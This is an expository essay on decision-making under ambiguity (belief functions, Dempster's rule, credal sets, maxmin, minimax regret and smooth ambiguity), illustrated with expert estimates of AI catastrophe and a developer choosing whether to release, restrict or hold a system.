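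A convex capacity does not fit these results. For gains, it would give the parts together no more weight than the whole, but the students gave them more. For losses, convexity allows the parts to have more weight, because the weight of a losing event is 1 minus the capacity of not losing. But it also implies that removing one or two numbers from the full set of 200 lowers the weight of a loss by no more than removing them from a set that already lacks a few. The students' weights fell by more when the numbers were removed from the full set, with median differences of 0.65 to 1.05 percentage points. The finding for gains is less secure. When Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu used a different method to repeat the comparison with the smallest excess, the median excess fell from 0.15 to 0.05 points and was only marginally significant. They did not repeat the comparisons with larger excesses for gains.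 Still, the students resemble people who give extra weight to both the best and the worst outcome, as neo-additive capacities do, more than they resemble the developer who gives catastrophe its lowest possible weight whenever catastrophe would pay.

Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu point out that a seller could exploit these weights by splitting up an insurance policy. With a median excess of 0.75 percentage points and a loss of 300 euros, a buyer with linear utility would pay about 2.25 euros more for two policies, one covering one number and the other covering three, than for a single policy covering all four. This works only if the buyer values each policy separately. A buyer who used the Choquet integral to revalue their whole position after each purchase would pay the same total either way.

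## Belief functions: evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

A capacity inferred from someone's choices combines their evidence with their attitude to ambiguity. The theory of belief functions separates the two, using a belief function to represent how far the evidence supports each event and how much support is left uncommitted, and a separate decision rule to represent the attitude to ambiguity. The statistician Arthur Dempster laid the theory's foundations in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. It is often called Dempster–Shafer theory.

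### Mass, Belief and Plausibility

Shafer's standard example is a witness who may be unreliable. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (Shafer, 1992), Betty reports that a tree has fallen on Shafer's car, and witnesses like her have been reliable 90% of the time. If Betty is reliable, a tree fell. If she isn't, her report is no evidence either way, since an unreliable witness can still happen to be right. The report therefore supports "a tree fell" to degree 0.9 and "no tree fell" to degree 0. The remaining 0.1 supports neither, whereas a probability distribution would have to divide it between the two.

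A mass function m spreads a total of 1 over sets of states. The mass on a set is the share of the evidence that points to the set as a whole without favouring any of its members. Two numbers for each event A follow from the masses:

Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B that lie inside A

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A = 1 − Bel(not A)

Belief in A is the support for A, and the plausibility of A is 1 minus the support against A. In the fallen tree example, belief is 0.9 and plausibility is 1.

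In the release example, the masses are 0.001 on catastrophe, 0.1 on ordinary failure, 0.85 on no failure and 0.049 on the set "catastrophe or no failure". The last mass is on a pair because the developer knows the probability of ordinary failure but not how the other 0.9 divides between catastrophe and no failure.

| Event | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary failure | 0.1 | 0.1 |
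| No failure | 0.85 | 0.899 |

The Beliefs equal the values of the cautious developer's capacity. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, explains that if we divide each mass among the members of its set in every possible way, we get a set of probability distributions. An event's Belief and Plausibility are the lowest and highest probabilities that these distributions give it. Here we can split the 0.049 in any proportion between catastrophe and no failure, so c ranges from 0.001 to 0.05.

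Every belief function is a convex capacity, but some convex capacities are not belief functions. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, gives the example of three exclusive events that cover all the possibilities, each with a probability of at most 1/2. Any two together must then have a probability of at least 1/2. No single event has a guaranteed probability above zero, so each of the three pairs would need a mass of 1/2. The masses would then total 1.5, but the masses of a belief function must sum to 1.

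### The half-seen die

Lohn's May 2026 brief applies this theory to AI catastrophe and starts with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that the next roll shows a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because only two faces are known to be blank. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the faces you have seen.

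Lohn writes such a state of evidence as a triplet [C, N, I], for certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. The three numbers sum to 1, and the die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

The same probability can correspond to different triplets of evidence for, evidence against and ignorance. An expert who gives catastrophe a 20% probability may have some evidence for it and none against, which is [0.2, 0, 0.8], or may be sure of the odds, which is [0.2, 0.8, 0]. An analyst who considers the expert only 30% reliable can, in the second case, multiply the first two numbers by 0.3 and assign the remainder to ignorance, which gives [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

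Lohn uses the triplets to reinterpret the 250-fold gap between the "skeptics", at 0.001, and the "concerned" group, at 0.25. The concerned group might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], with a Plausibility of only 0.25, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with almost no evidence for catastrophe but a Plausibility of 0.997. The two groups could even have the same Belief and differ only in how much evidence they see against catastrophe, with the skeptics at [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group at [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility, and thinks the groups' stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs do differ.

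An event can have a Plausibility near 1 simply because nobody has looked for evidence against it, and its opposite will often have a Plausibility near 1 too. For example, if the values for evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance are [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], catastrophe has a Plausibility of 0.997 and no catastrophe has 0.999. Lohn expects that some "alarmingly large" Plausibilities may motivate stronger policy, so high values need careful handling.

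### From a triplet to a probability

The reinterpretation depends on how a triplet becomes a probability. Lohn uses C/(C + N), which drops ignorance and rescales the rest. For the die, this makes sense if the three visible faces are a fair sample of all six. Evidence about AI catastrophe is not a sample in that way, and the ratio is very sensitive when both numbers are small. For example, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] becomes 0.25, and [0.001, 0.001, 0.998] becomes 0.5. [0.001, 0, 0.999] becomes 1, so an expert with very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it would be treated as certain of it. If all the mass is on ignorance, the formula is undefined.

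Philippe Smets proposed dividing the mass on each set equally among its members. He called this the pignistic rule, from the Latin for a wager. With two states, it gives a probability of C + I/2, so the triplet that earlier became 0.25 now becomes 0.499. For the two groups with equal Belief, the skeptics' probability rises from 0.001 to 0.2505 and the concerned group's from 0.25 to 0.4995. The gap between them therefore shrinks from 250-fold to about twofold, although the evidence is the same.

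A footnote in Lohn's brief says that under C/(C + N), ignorance works like a uniform prior, meaning a starting probability of 0.5. The calculation does not bear this out. Pearl shows that when someone combines a belief function with a prior by Dempster's rule, each state's likelihood is the total mass of the sets that contain it. (A likelihood is the probability of getting the evidence if that state is the true one, up to a common factor.) For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the likelihoods are 0.997 for catastrophe and 0.999 for no catastrophe. Starting from 0.5, the updated probability is

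0.997 / (0.997 + 0.999) = 0.4995

For the posterior to be 0.25, the prior would have to be just over 0.25, because this evidence barely distinguishes the two states. The footnote would be right if C and N themselves were the likelihoods, but then the ignorance would not affect the result.

### Combining two experts

Dempster's rule combines evidence from separate sources, and Lohn introduces the problem with a murder. Mrs. Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If there was one killer and the witnesses' reliabilities are independent, there are four cases:

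| Reliable witnesses | Probability before comparing the accusations | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.60 | Impossible |
| Only Mrs. Peacock | 0.20 | Mustard did it |
| Only Miss Scarlett | 0.15 | Plum did it |
| Neither | 0.05 | Nothing |

Dempster's rule removes the impossible case and divides the probabilities of the other cases by their total, 0.4. This gives a Belief of 0.5 in Mustard's guilt and 0.375 in Plum's, with 0.125 left as ignorance. Ronald Yager proposed leaving 0.2 and 0.15 as they are and adding the conflicting 0.6 to ignorance. Dempster's rule treats the contradiction as showing that the witnesses can't both be reliable, while Yager's treats it as a reason to claim less knowledge.

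Dempster's rule takes each mass that one source assigns to a set of states and multiplies it by each mass from the other source. It assigns each product to the states that the two sets share. The products from sets that share no state add up to the conflict K, and the rule divides the remaining products by 1 − K.

Lohn works through two experts who put catastrophe at 15% and 20%, treating the remainder in three ways.

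| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| All evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| All evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Mixed (30% reliability) | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Mixed (30% reliability) | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

If the remainder is ignorance, each expert has some evidence for catastrophe and none against it. Their evidence fails to establish catastrophe only if both pieces fail, so the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the remainder is evidence against catastrophe, the mass on which the experts agree is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for no catastrophe. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule leaves out the conflict and gives catastrophe 0.03/0.71 = 0.042, below both experts' figures.

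That last result implicitly assumes even starting odds, because Dempster's rule with two states is Bayes' theorem from even odds when the experts admit no ignorance. The rule therefore treats any figure below 50% as evidence against catastrophe. But an expert's 15% normally already includes the expert's own starting probability. If both experts began at 1% and their independent evidence raised them to 15% and 20%, then both have found strong evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem gives a combined probability of 0.81. An analyst who asks only for the two final figures can't tell whether the combined probability should be 0.042 or 0.81. This supports Lohn's proposal to ask about evidence directly and counts against putting stated probabilities into the rule.

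Yager's rule is also awkward because, unlike Dempster's, its result can depend on the order in which the experts are combined. If a third expert gives 50% with no ignorance, combining the first two experts and then the third yields a Belief of 0.16, but combining the second and third and then the first yields 0.09.

### Experts who read the same papers

Pearl lists two assumptions behind Dempster's rule, independence and its treatment of conflict, and Shafer calls independence the essential condition. AI experts plainly violate it, because they read the same papers, use the same models and talk to each other. Suppose ten experts have the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85] because all ten have read one argument that they consider 15% likely to be sound. The combined Belief should stay at 0.15, but Dempster's rule gives 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 0.80. If their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] instead, the rule gives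 a combined Belief of about 3 in 100 million. Repetition therefore pushes Belief towards 1 if the analyst counted the 85% as ignorance, and towards 0 if the analyst counted it as evidence against.

The effect of assuming independence in the two-expert case can be measured. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* describes a way to generalise Dempster's rule by replacing the product of the masses with any joint assignment that agrees with each source's own masses. For the triplets with ignorance, the combined Belief can then range from 0.20, if the first expert's evidence is good only when the second's is, to 0.35, if the two are never good together. For the triplets without ignorance, it ranges from 0 to 0.158. The figures of 0.32 and 0.042 are single points in those ranges that result from assuming independence, which nobody has checked.

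Lohn recognises the problem and recommends logarithmic pooling when experts have reviewed the same evidence, so that their agreement doesn't count as extra evidence. This method raises each expert's masses to a power, multiplies the results across experts and rescales them. The experts' powers sum to 1. With equal powers, [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] become roughly [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which is between the two experts' assessments.

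However, the brief's stated reason for preferring this method to averaging is wrong. Lohn says that logarithmic pooling has "external Bayesianity" and takes this to mean that the order of combining experts does not matter. Statisticians use the term for a different property. Suppose everyone receives the same new evidence and agrees on its likelihoods. A pooling method is externally Bayesian if updating before pooling gives the same result as pooling before updating. Logarithmic pooling has this property, which averaging generally lacks.

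The result of logarithmic pooling can depend on the order in which probabilities are combined. Suppose 0.15, 0.20 and 0.50 are pooled two at a time with equal weights. Pooling 0.15 with 0.20 first, then the result with 0.50, gives 0.314. Pooling 0.20 with 0.50 first, then the result with 0.15, gives 0.229. Pooling all three at once gives 0.261. The results differ because the last probability included gets half the total weight, and averaging two at a time has the same problem. Lohn describes one comparison in which A and B are each combined with C before being combined with each other. This gives the same result as combining A with B first and then with C, but so does averaging.

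In logarithmic pooling, too, a zero from one expert makes the pooled value zero. If one expert has [0.15, 0, 0.85] and the other has [0.2, 0.8, 0], only the product for catastrophe is above zero. After rescaling, the pooled Belief in catastrophe is 1, although neither expert had a Belief above 0.2.

### Zadeh's paradox

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, published a similar objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. Two doctors examine a patient who must have meningitis, a concussion or a brain tumour. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* uses an example in which one doctor gives meningitis 0.9 and the tumour 0.1, and the other gives the concussion 0.9 and the tumour 0.1. The products for conflicting diagnoses, 0.9 × 0.9, 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9, add up to 0.99. The doctors agree only on the tumour, with a product of 0.1 × 0.1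 = 0.01. The rule discards the conflict and divides by 0.01, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors considered it unlikely.

The same result follows from any numbers, as long as each doctor gives the tumour some mass and rules out the diagnosis the other thinks most likely. It would be just as odd with experts on AI. If one expert gives catastrophe 0.9 and ordinary failure 0.1, and another gives no failure 0.9 and ordinary failure 0.1, Dempster's rule makes ordinary failure certain. Under Yager's rule, ordinary failure has a Belief of 0.01 and the other 0.99 is ignorance about all three states. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed an intermediate rule that assigns each conflicting product to the set of states that either source supports, so 0.81 goes to "catastrophe or no failure".

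Defenders of Dempster's rule say the problem lies in the inputs. A doctor who gives concussion no mass, not even as part of a larger set, has declared it impossible. If the patient can have neither concussion nor meningitis, only the tumour remains, and a Bayesian who trusted both doctors completely would reach the same conclusion. Wilson, in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013), finds Shafer's 1984 answer to Zadeh convincing. According to *Zadeh Example*, the documentation for a software package, Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the surprising result comes from how Zadeh modelled the situation.

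A small calculation supports the defence by showing that the paradox depends on treating the doctors as infallible. If each doctor is 99% reliable, 0.01 of each doctor's mass goes to ignorance, and Dempster's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 0.40. At 90% reliability, the tumour gets 0.13, and meningitis and concussion get 0.41 each.

*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects to discounting the sources only after the answer looks wrong, and points out that no principled threshold separates acceptable from excessive conflict. A limit of 0.70 would accept a result with conflict of 0.6999 and reject one with 0.7001. The objection is fair when analysts adjust their inputs afterwards, but has less force when they set the reliabilities in advance. Smets instead left the conflict on the empty set, which, as *General combination rules for qualitative and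 quantitative beliefs* (2009) explains, treats the list of states as possibly incomplete. This may suit AI, where two confident experts could both be wrong because nobody listed what will actually happen.

### Choosing an act

Belief and Plausibility do not determine a choice by themselves. Strat (1990) explains in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions* that when information is insufficient, any theory that recommends an act has to add an assumption.

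Jean-Yves Jaffray supplied one in the late 1980s with a linear utility theory for belief functions. For acts with known probabilities, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived expected utility from a complete ranking, continuity and independence. Jaffray applied the same conditions to mass functions over outcomes. Independence makes the value of an act linear in the masses, so it is a sum of m(B) × V(B), where V(B) is the value of knowing only that the outcome lies in the set B. A further dominance condition makes V(B) depend only on the worst and best outcomes in B:

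V(B) = α × u(worst in B) + (1 − α) × u(best in B)

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures pessimism. For a set with a single outcome, the worst and best outcomes are the same, so α has no effect. The rule therefore reduces to ordinary expected utility when all probabilities are known, and α matters only when the evidence assigns probability to a set of several outcomes without dividing it among them.

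In the release example, this happens only for the mass of 0.049 on "catastrophe or no failure". The other masses contribute −1 − 1 + 8.5 = 6.5 to release's score. The 0.049 adds 0.49 in the best case and −49 in the worst, so release scores 6.99 − 49.49α. Restrict scores 3.096 − 5.096α, and hold scores 0. Release is best when α is below about 0.088, restrict from there to about 0.608, and hold above that. When α = 1, the scores for release and restrict equal their Choquet integrals, −42.5 and −2.

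So the developer needs only slight pessimism to reject release, but much more to reject restrict. In the general version of Jaffray's theory, as Denœux describes it, α can also vary from set to set. A developer might be more pessimistic about an unknown outcome with a worst value of −1000 and a best of 10 than about one with a worst value of −100 and a best of 4, and could then reject release while being only mildly pessimistic about restrict.

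Strat interprets a fixed α as the chooser's probability that the ambiguity will resolve unfavourably. This makes α easier to explain, but which state is unfavourable depends on the act, as with decision weights. For that reason, α is better understood as an attitude towards ambiguity than as a probability.

Smets's pignistic rule avoids this by turning the masses into one probability distribution before any choice is made. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.001 + 0.0245 = 0.0255 for every act. Restrict has the highest value, at 0.55, and release has a value of −17.8. The table compares these results with the extremes of Jaffray's rule and with the rescaling that Lohn uses, extended to three states.

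| Rule | Release | Restrict | Hold | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case (α = 0) | 6.99 | 3.10 | 0 | Release |
| Rescaling, ignorance dropped | 6.83 | 3.05 | 0 | Release |
| Pignistic | −17.76 | 0.55 | 0 | Restrict |
| Worst case (α = 1) | −42.50 | −2.00 | 0 | Hold |

Rescaling to C/(C + N) is almost as optimistic as assuming the best case, because it discards the 0.049 assigned to ignorance, which makes up nearly all of the upper probability of catastrophe. An analyst who used it as a neutral way to report a probability would in effect be recommending release.

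Denœux recounts two arguments that Smets gave for the pignistic rule. The first is that someone who bets without a single probability distribution can accept a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. The second is that if a known lottery decides which of two mass functions applies, it should not matter whether we convert them to probabilities before or after mixing them, and only the equal split meets this requirement. Shafer, replying to a similar betting argument, asks why a person should name one price at which they would both buy and sell a bet. Someone who declines to bet, or who sets a lower price for buying than for selling, isn't guaranteed to lose money.

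The equal split has its own drawback, because it depends on how we list the states. Suppose the developer divides catastrophe into two kinds, such as misuse and loss of control, that are almost equally bad. The 0.049 now covers three states, two of which are catastrophes. The total probability of catastrophe rises to about 0.034, restrict falls to −0.30, and hold becomes the best act, even though the developer has learned nothing. Jaffray's rule is barely affected, since the worst and best outcomes are almost the same as before. Denœux makes the same objection to equal weights under complete ignorance, using the example of an investor who splits one economic scenario according to whether there is life on Mars and ends up buying different shares.

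The pignistic rule also removes ambiguity aversion. In Ellsberg's urn, the evidence puts 1/3 on red and 2/3 on "black or yellow", so the rule gives each colour 1/3 and implies indifference in both choices. Under Jaffray's rule, any fixed α above 1/2 produces the usual preferences for A over B and D over C. The developer who uses the pignistic rule treats 0.0255 exactly as if a long record had established it. Belief functions were supposed to change this feature of expected utility theory.

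### Provability and truth

The computer scientist Judea Pearl raised the most general objection. He argues that Belief is a probability of provability, the chance that the available evidence is enough to prove an event, while decisions normally require the probability that the event is true. Someone repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, and could waste money by replacing parts based on how likely it is that they could prove the fault.

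Pearl's example of a sandwich shows how much Belief and probability can differ. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich and will pay Paul 1,000 dollars if Peter guesses which. Peter tosses a fair coin to decide, so Paul's probability of winning is 1/2 whichever sandwich she made. But Paul's Belief in winning is 0, because neither result of the toss proves a win when the filling is unknown. Learning the filling would raise this Belief to 1/2, whether it is ham or turkey. Pearl concludes that someone guided by Belief would therefore pay to learn the filling, even though the information is useless.

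Pearl also objects that masses on sets cannot express conditional probabilities, and much expert knowledge is conditional. For example, suppose the rule "if A then B" has certainty 0.9 and the rule "if not A then B" has certainty 0.7. Intuitively, the probability of B should be between 0.7 and 0.9. The usual belief-function encoding gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, because if we don't know whether A is true, we can prove B only when both rules hold. Arguments about AI catastrophe tend to have this conditional form, with separate cases for fast and slow progress or for open and closed models. If an analyst split one case into several, each with its own rule, Belief in the conclusion would fall further, even though the argument had become more detailed.

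Shafer replies that the probability of truth sometimes does not exist in any useful sense. We may know how often witnesses like Betty are reliable but have no figures on how often trees fall on parked cars. Asking someone for the probability that a tree fell is then asking them to make up a number. Shafer also rejects the principle behind the sandwich story because it relies on conditional belief, which Shafer considers meaningful only where probability theory or an equivalent safeguard governs how new information arrives. Wilson had pointed out that sets of probabilities violate the principle as well. That defence works against Pearl's general principle, but it is harder to accept in the story itself, where everyone can see that the chance is one half. According to the later abstract of *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, Pearl's argument is correct on its assumptions, but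 those assumptions are open to question.

Lohn cites Pearl as a critic who nevertheless praises belief functions as "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". The next sentence of Pearl's abstract adds that the available methods for reaching decisions cannot use this richness. Once an analyst combines the evidence with a prior, only the likelihood of each state matters, and multiplying likelihoods gives the same answer with less work. Lohn's two extra questions can still help experts describe their evidence, but the method for combining their answers seems unnecessary.

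Shafer's examples suggest a limit on using belief functions for AI. Belief functions work best when we can calibrate a source on other questions, as with the witnesses who resemble Betty. Forecasters have track records on other questions, but a forecaster who says 15% has not testified that a catastrophe will happen, so their reliability would not prove that one will or won't. The 30% reliability in Lohn's example is assumed, and with real AI experts someone would have to judge reliability without past catastrophes to check it against.

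## Sets of probabilities and the rules for choosing with them

A set of probabilities requires neither masses nor reliability scores, which are hard to justify when nobody has seen a catastrophe. The analyst only has to judge which probability distributions are consistent with the evidence. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued for representing belief this way in 1974, and the statistician Peter Walley developed the mathematics in full in a 1991 book. But each act then has many expected utilities, one for each distribution, and theorists disagree about how to compare acts using them.

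### Credal sets and ranges of expected utility

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all consistent with the evidence. In the release example, it contains one distribution for each value of c from 0.001 to 0.05. An event's lower and upper probabilities are its smallest and largest probabilities in the set, and an act's lower and upper expectations are its smallest and largest expected utilities. The lower and upper expectations are −42.5 and 6.99 for release, −2 and 3.10 for restrict, and both 0 for hold.

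Walley interpreted lower and upper expectations as prices. Troffaes (2018) explains in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that a person will buy an act at any price below its lower expectation and sell it at any price above its upper expectation. At prices in between, the person is not committed to buying or selling. Levi thought of a credal set as unresolved conflict, since one person can be as divided as a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member has one precise distribution.

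A set could also mean only that a person has a precise probability but hasn't worked out what it is. Katie Steele, whom the encyclopedia cites, points out that this weaker reading can't justify the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn. One of the distributions in the set would be the person's real one, and no single distribution fits those choices. Anyone who uses credal sets to defend ambiguity aversion therefore has to hold that the belief itself is imprecise.

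Convex capacities and belief functions are special cases of credal sets. A convex capacity corresponds to its core, and a belief function corresponds to the distributions we get by dividing its masses in every possible way. In both cases, the lower probabilities of the events determine the whole set. Other credal sets contain more information than their lower probabilities do. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) notes that two different sets can have the same lower and upper probabilities.

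For example, suppose an analyst thinks misuse is exactly twice as likely as loss of control to cause a catastrophe, and puts the probability between 0 and 0.02 for misuse and between 0 and 0.01 for loss of control. A contract that gains 1 unit of utility after a catastrophe from misuse and loses 2 after one from loss of control has an expected utility of 0 under every distribution in this set. If we keep only the lower and upper probability of each event, we lose the ratio, and the contract's expected utility could be anything from −0.02 to 0.02.

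### Maxmin and alpha-maxmin

Maxmin chooses the act with the highest lower expectation. The developer holds, because 0 is higher than −2 and −42.5. Maxmin and the Choquet integral agree here because the capacity is convex, but they can differ for other credal sets, as they do for the linked coins.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave maxmin an axiomatic basis in 1989. They kept Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion, the preference for mixing equally good acts, but required independence only for mixtures with an act that has the same outcome in every state and so cannot hedge anything. They proved that anyone who satisfies their axioms chooses as if applying maxmin to a unique closed and convex set of distributions (convex means that every average of two members is also a member). This set is derived from the person's choices and may differ from the set that the evidence leaves open. For example,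 someone who thinks c could be 0.2 but is only mildly pessimistic might choose as if c could be at most 0.05.

Troffaes describes maxmin as the best reply in a game against nature, in which nature sees the chosen act and then picks the worst distribution for that act. This game is a good model of a contest with an intelligent attacker but a poor model of ignorance about c, because the value of c does not depend on what the developer decides.

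Maxmin also has a technical flaw, which Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* illustrates with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. One bet pays a pound if the next toss lands heads, and the other pays a pound only if the next ten tosses all do. The first bet dominates the second, because its expected value is higher unless the coin always or never lands heads, when the two are equal. But maxmin ranks them equally, because both have an expected value of 0 if the coin never lands heads. If the ten-toss bet pays an extra penny whatever happens, maxmin prefers it. Removing dominated acts before applying maxmin breaks the tie in the original case, but it doesn't change the preference in the second, because the extra penny stops the ten-toss bet from being dominated.

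Alpha-maxmin is less pessimistic. Van Oosten and Wang credit the modern version to Ghirardato and colleagues (2004), and it resembles a rule that Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 for choice under complete ignorance. It scores an act as

α × (lower expectation) + (1 − α) × (upper expectation)

In the release example, this gives the same scores as Jaffray's rule with a fixed α, so the developer again releases below about 0.088, restricts between that and about 0.61, and holds above 0.61.

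Because alpha-maxmin uses only the two extreme expectations, it has the same problem with the two coin bets. It also does not account for whether most plausible values of c lie near 0.001 or near 0.05.

### Minimax regret

An act's regret under a distribution is the highest expected utility any available act has under that distribution, minus the act's own. The minimax regret rule is to choose the act whose largest regret over the credal set is smallest.

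| Act | Regret at c = 0.001 | Regret at c = 0.05 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 42.50 | 42.50 |
| Restrict | 3.89 | 2.00 | 3.89 |
| Hold | 6.99 | 0 | 6.99 |

The developer chooses to restrict. Unlike maxmin, the rule counts the benefits lost by holding if the system turns out to be fairly safe. It never prefers a dominated act, and Bradley says it also rejects the ten-toss bet with the extra penny.

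The weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose someone offers the developer a fourth act, a contract that loses 1 without a catastrophe and gains 139 with one. Its expected utility is 140c − 1, which is −0.86 at the low end of the range and 6 at the high end, c = 0.05. The contract is the best act at the high end, so restrict's regret there rises from 2 to 8. The largest regrets are now 48.5 for release, 8 for restrict, 6.99 for hold and 7.85 for the contract. Under minimax regret, the developer should now hold instead of restrict, even though the payoffs of both acts are unchanged and the developer would not take the contract.

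Bradley counts this as a failure of consistency. A defender could reply that regret is about missed opportunities, so those opportunities should matter. That reply is harder to accept for public decisions, because anyone who can add a proposal to the agenda could use it to influence the choice between the others.

### E-admissibility and maximality

The rules so far nearly always select a single act. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits every act that has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. Walley's rule, maximality, compares acts in pairs. It rejects an act f only if some other act g has a higher expected utility under every distribution, or equivalently if

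lower expectation of (g − f) > 0

In the release example, both rules permit all three acts, since each act is best for some value of c in the range.

Troffaes gives an example where the two rules disagree. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7, and you can take one of six bets.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
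| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

E-admissibility permits bets 1, 2 and 3, and maximality also permits bet 5. Bet 5 is never the best of the six, because bet 2 beats it when the probability of heads is below 0.41 and bet 3 beats it when the probability is above 0.35. But no single bet beats it throughout the range. Maxmin also selects bet 5, so a cautious person can choose an act that no member of the committee thinks best.

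Troffaes also considers a weaker rule, interval dominance, which rejects an act only if its upper expectation is below another act's lower expectation. It permits bet 6 too, although bet 1 has a higher expectation than bet 6 at every probability in the range. This happens because the rule compares bet 6's upper expectation with bet 1's lower expectation without accounting for both bets being on the same coin.

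Levi argued that people should choose an act only if it is best by some permissible standard. Bradley prefers maximality because E-admissibility can reject an act from a larger set of options even when it permits that act in every pairwise comparison. For instance, bet 5 is E-admissible when the only alternative is bet 2 or when the only alternative is bet 3, but not when all three bets are available.

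The dispute disappears if the chooser is willing to randomise, because the two rules then permit the same acts. Taking bet 3 with probability 0.8 and bet 2 with probability 0.2 gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is better than the 2.35 from bet 5. However, a regulator might not be able to defend making a decision by lottery.

### Smooth ambiguity

In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a model that weights the distributions by how plausible they are. It uses a second-order probability μ, which says how likely each distribution is to be the right one, and a function φ applied to the expected utilities:

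V(act) = sum over all distributions p of μ(p) × φ(expected utility of the act under p)

If φ is a straight line, the model reduces to ordinary expected utility with the average distribution. If φ flattens as expected utility rises, the person dislikes acts whose expected utility varies from one distribution to another. This is ambiguity aversion, and it parallels the risk aversion produced by a flattening utility function. The model thus represents beliefs with μ and the attitude to ambiguity with φ.

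Suppose the developer gives c = 0.05 a weight of 0.0816 and c = 0.001 the rest, which keeps the mean at the best guess of 0.005. Let φ(x) = −exp(−0.1x). The certainty equivalent in the table is the guaranteed utility that the developer finds exactly as good as the act.

| Act | At c = 0.001 | At c = 0.05 | Average | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 6.99 | −42.50 | 2.95 | −18.2 |
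| Restrict | 3.10 | −2.00 | 2.68 | 2.57 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This developer restricts. The developer who knows from a long record that c is 0.005 has a single distribution, so φ changes nothing and release is still best, with a value of 2.95.

Very slight aversion to ambiguity is enough to make the developer give up releasing, since release led restrict by only 0.27. If we replace the 0.1 in φ with other numbers, the developer switches from release to restrict at about 0.003 and from restrict to hold at about 1.24. As the number grows, the choices approach those of maxmin. These thresholds depend on the scale of utility, so we can't use a coefficient from one problem in another without rescaling it.

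The obvious objection is that someone who can't settle on a value for c is unlikely to know the exact probability of each value. The weight of 0.0816 is as precise as the 0.005 it replaces. A defender can answer that the range of reasonable choices for μ matters less than it seems, which is partly true in this example. With φ as above, the developer still restricts if the weight on 0.05 is 0.3, although the mean of c is then 0.0157.

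### Penalties for departing from a baseline

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent borrowed another approach from robust control theory, in which engineers design controllers that still work when their model of the machine is somewhat wrong. The decision-maker starts from a baseline distribution and asks how badly an act would do under others. No distribution is off limits, but each one incurs a penalty that grows with its distance from the baseline:

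value = minimum over all distributions q of [expected utility under q + ξ × distance of q from the baseline]

The distance is usually relative entropy, the sum of q(s) × log(q(s)/p(s)) over the states s, where p is the baseline. A large ξ penalizes departures from the baseline heavily and brings the choice close to expected utility. A small ξ allows more pessimism. Maxmin treats all distributions in a fixed set equally and ignores the rest, while a penalty makes distributions count gradually less the further they are from the baseline.

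Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, distinguish doubt about how much weight to give each model from the suspicion that every model is wrong, and propose a separate penalty for each. When the doubt concerns the weights and the distance is relative entropy, their formula becomes a case of smooth ambiguity, and ξ = 10 gives exactly the φ used above. The developer's caution then amounts to putting more weight on c = 0.05. The minimising weight on that value rises from 0.0816 to 0.93 for release but only to 0.13 for restrict, because the two values of c make much less difference to that act.

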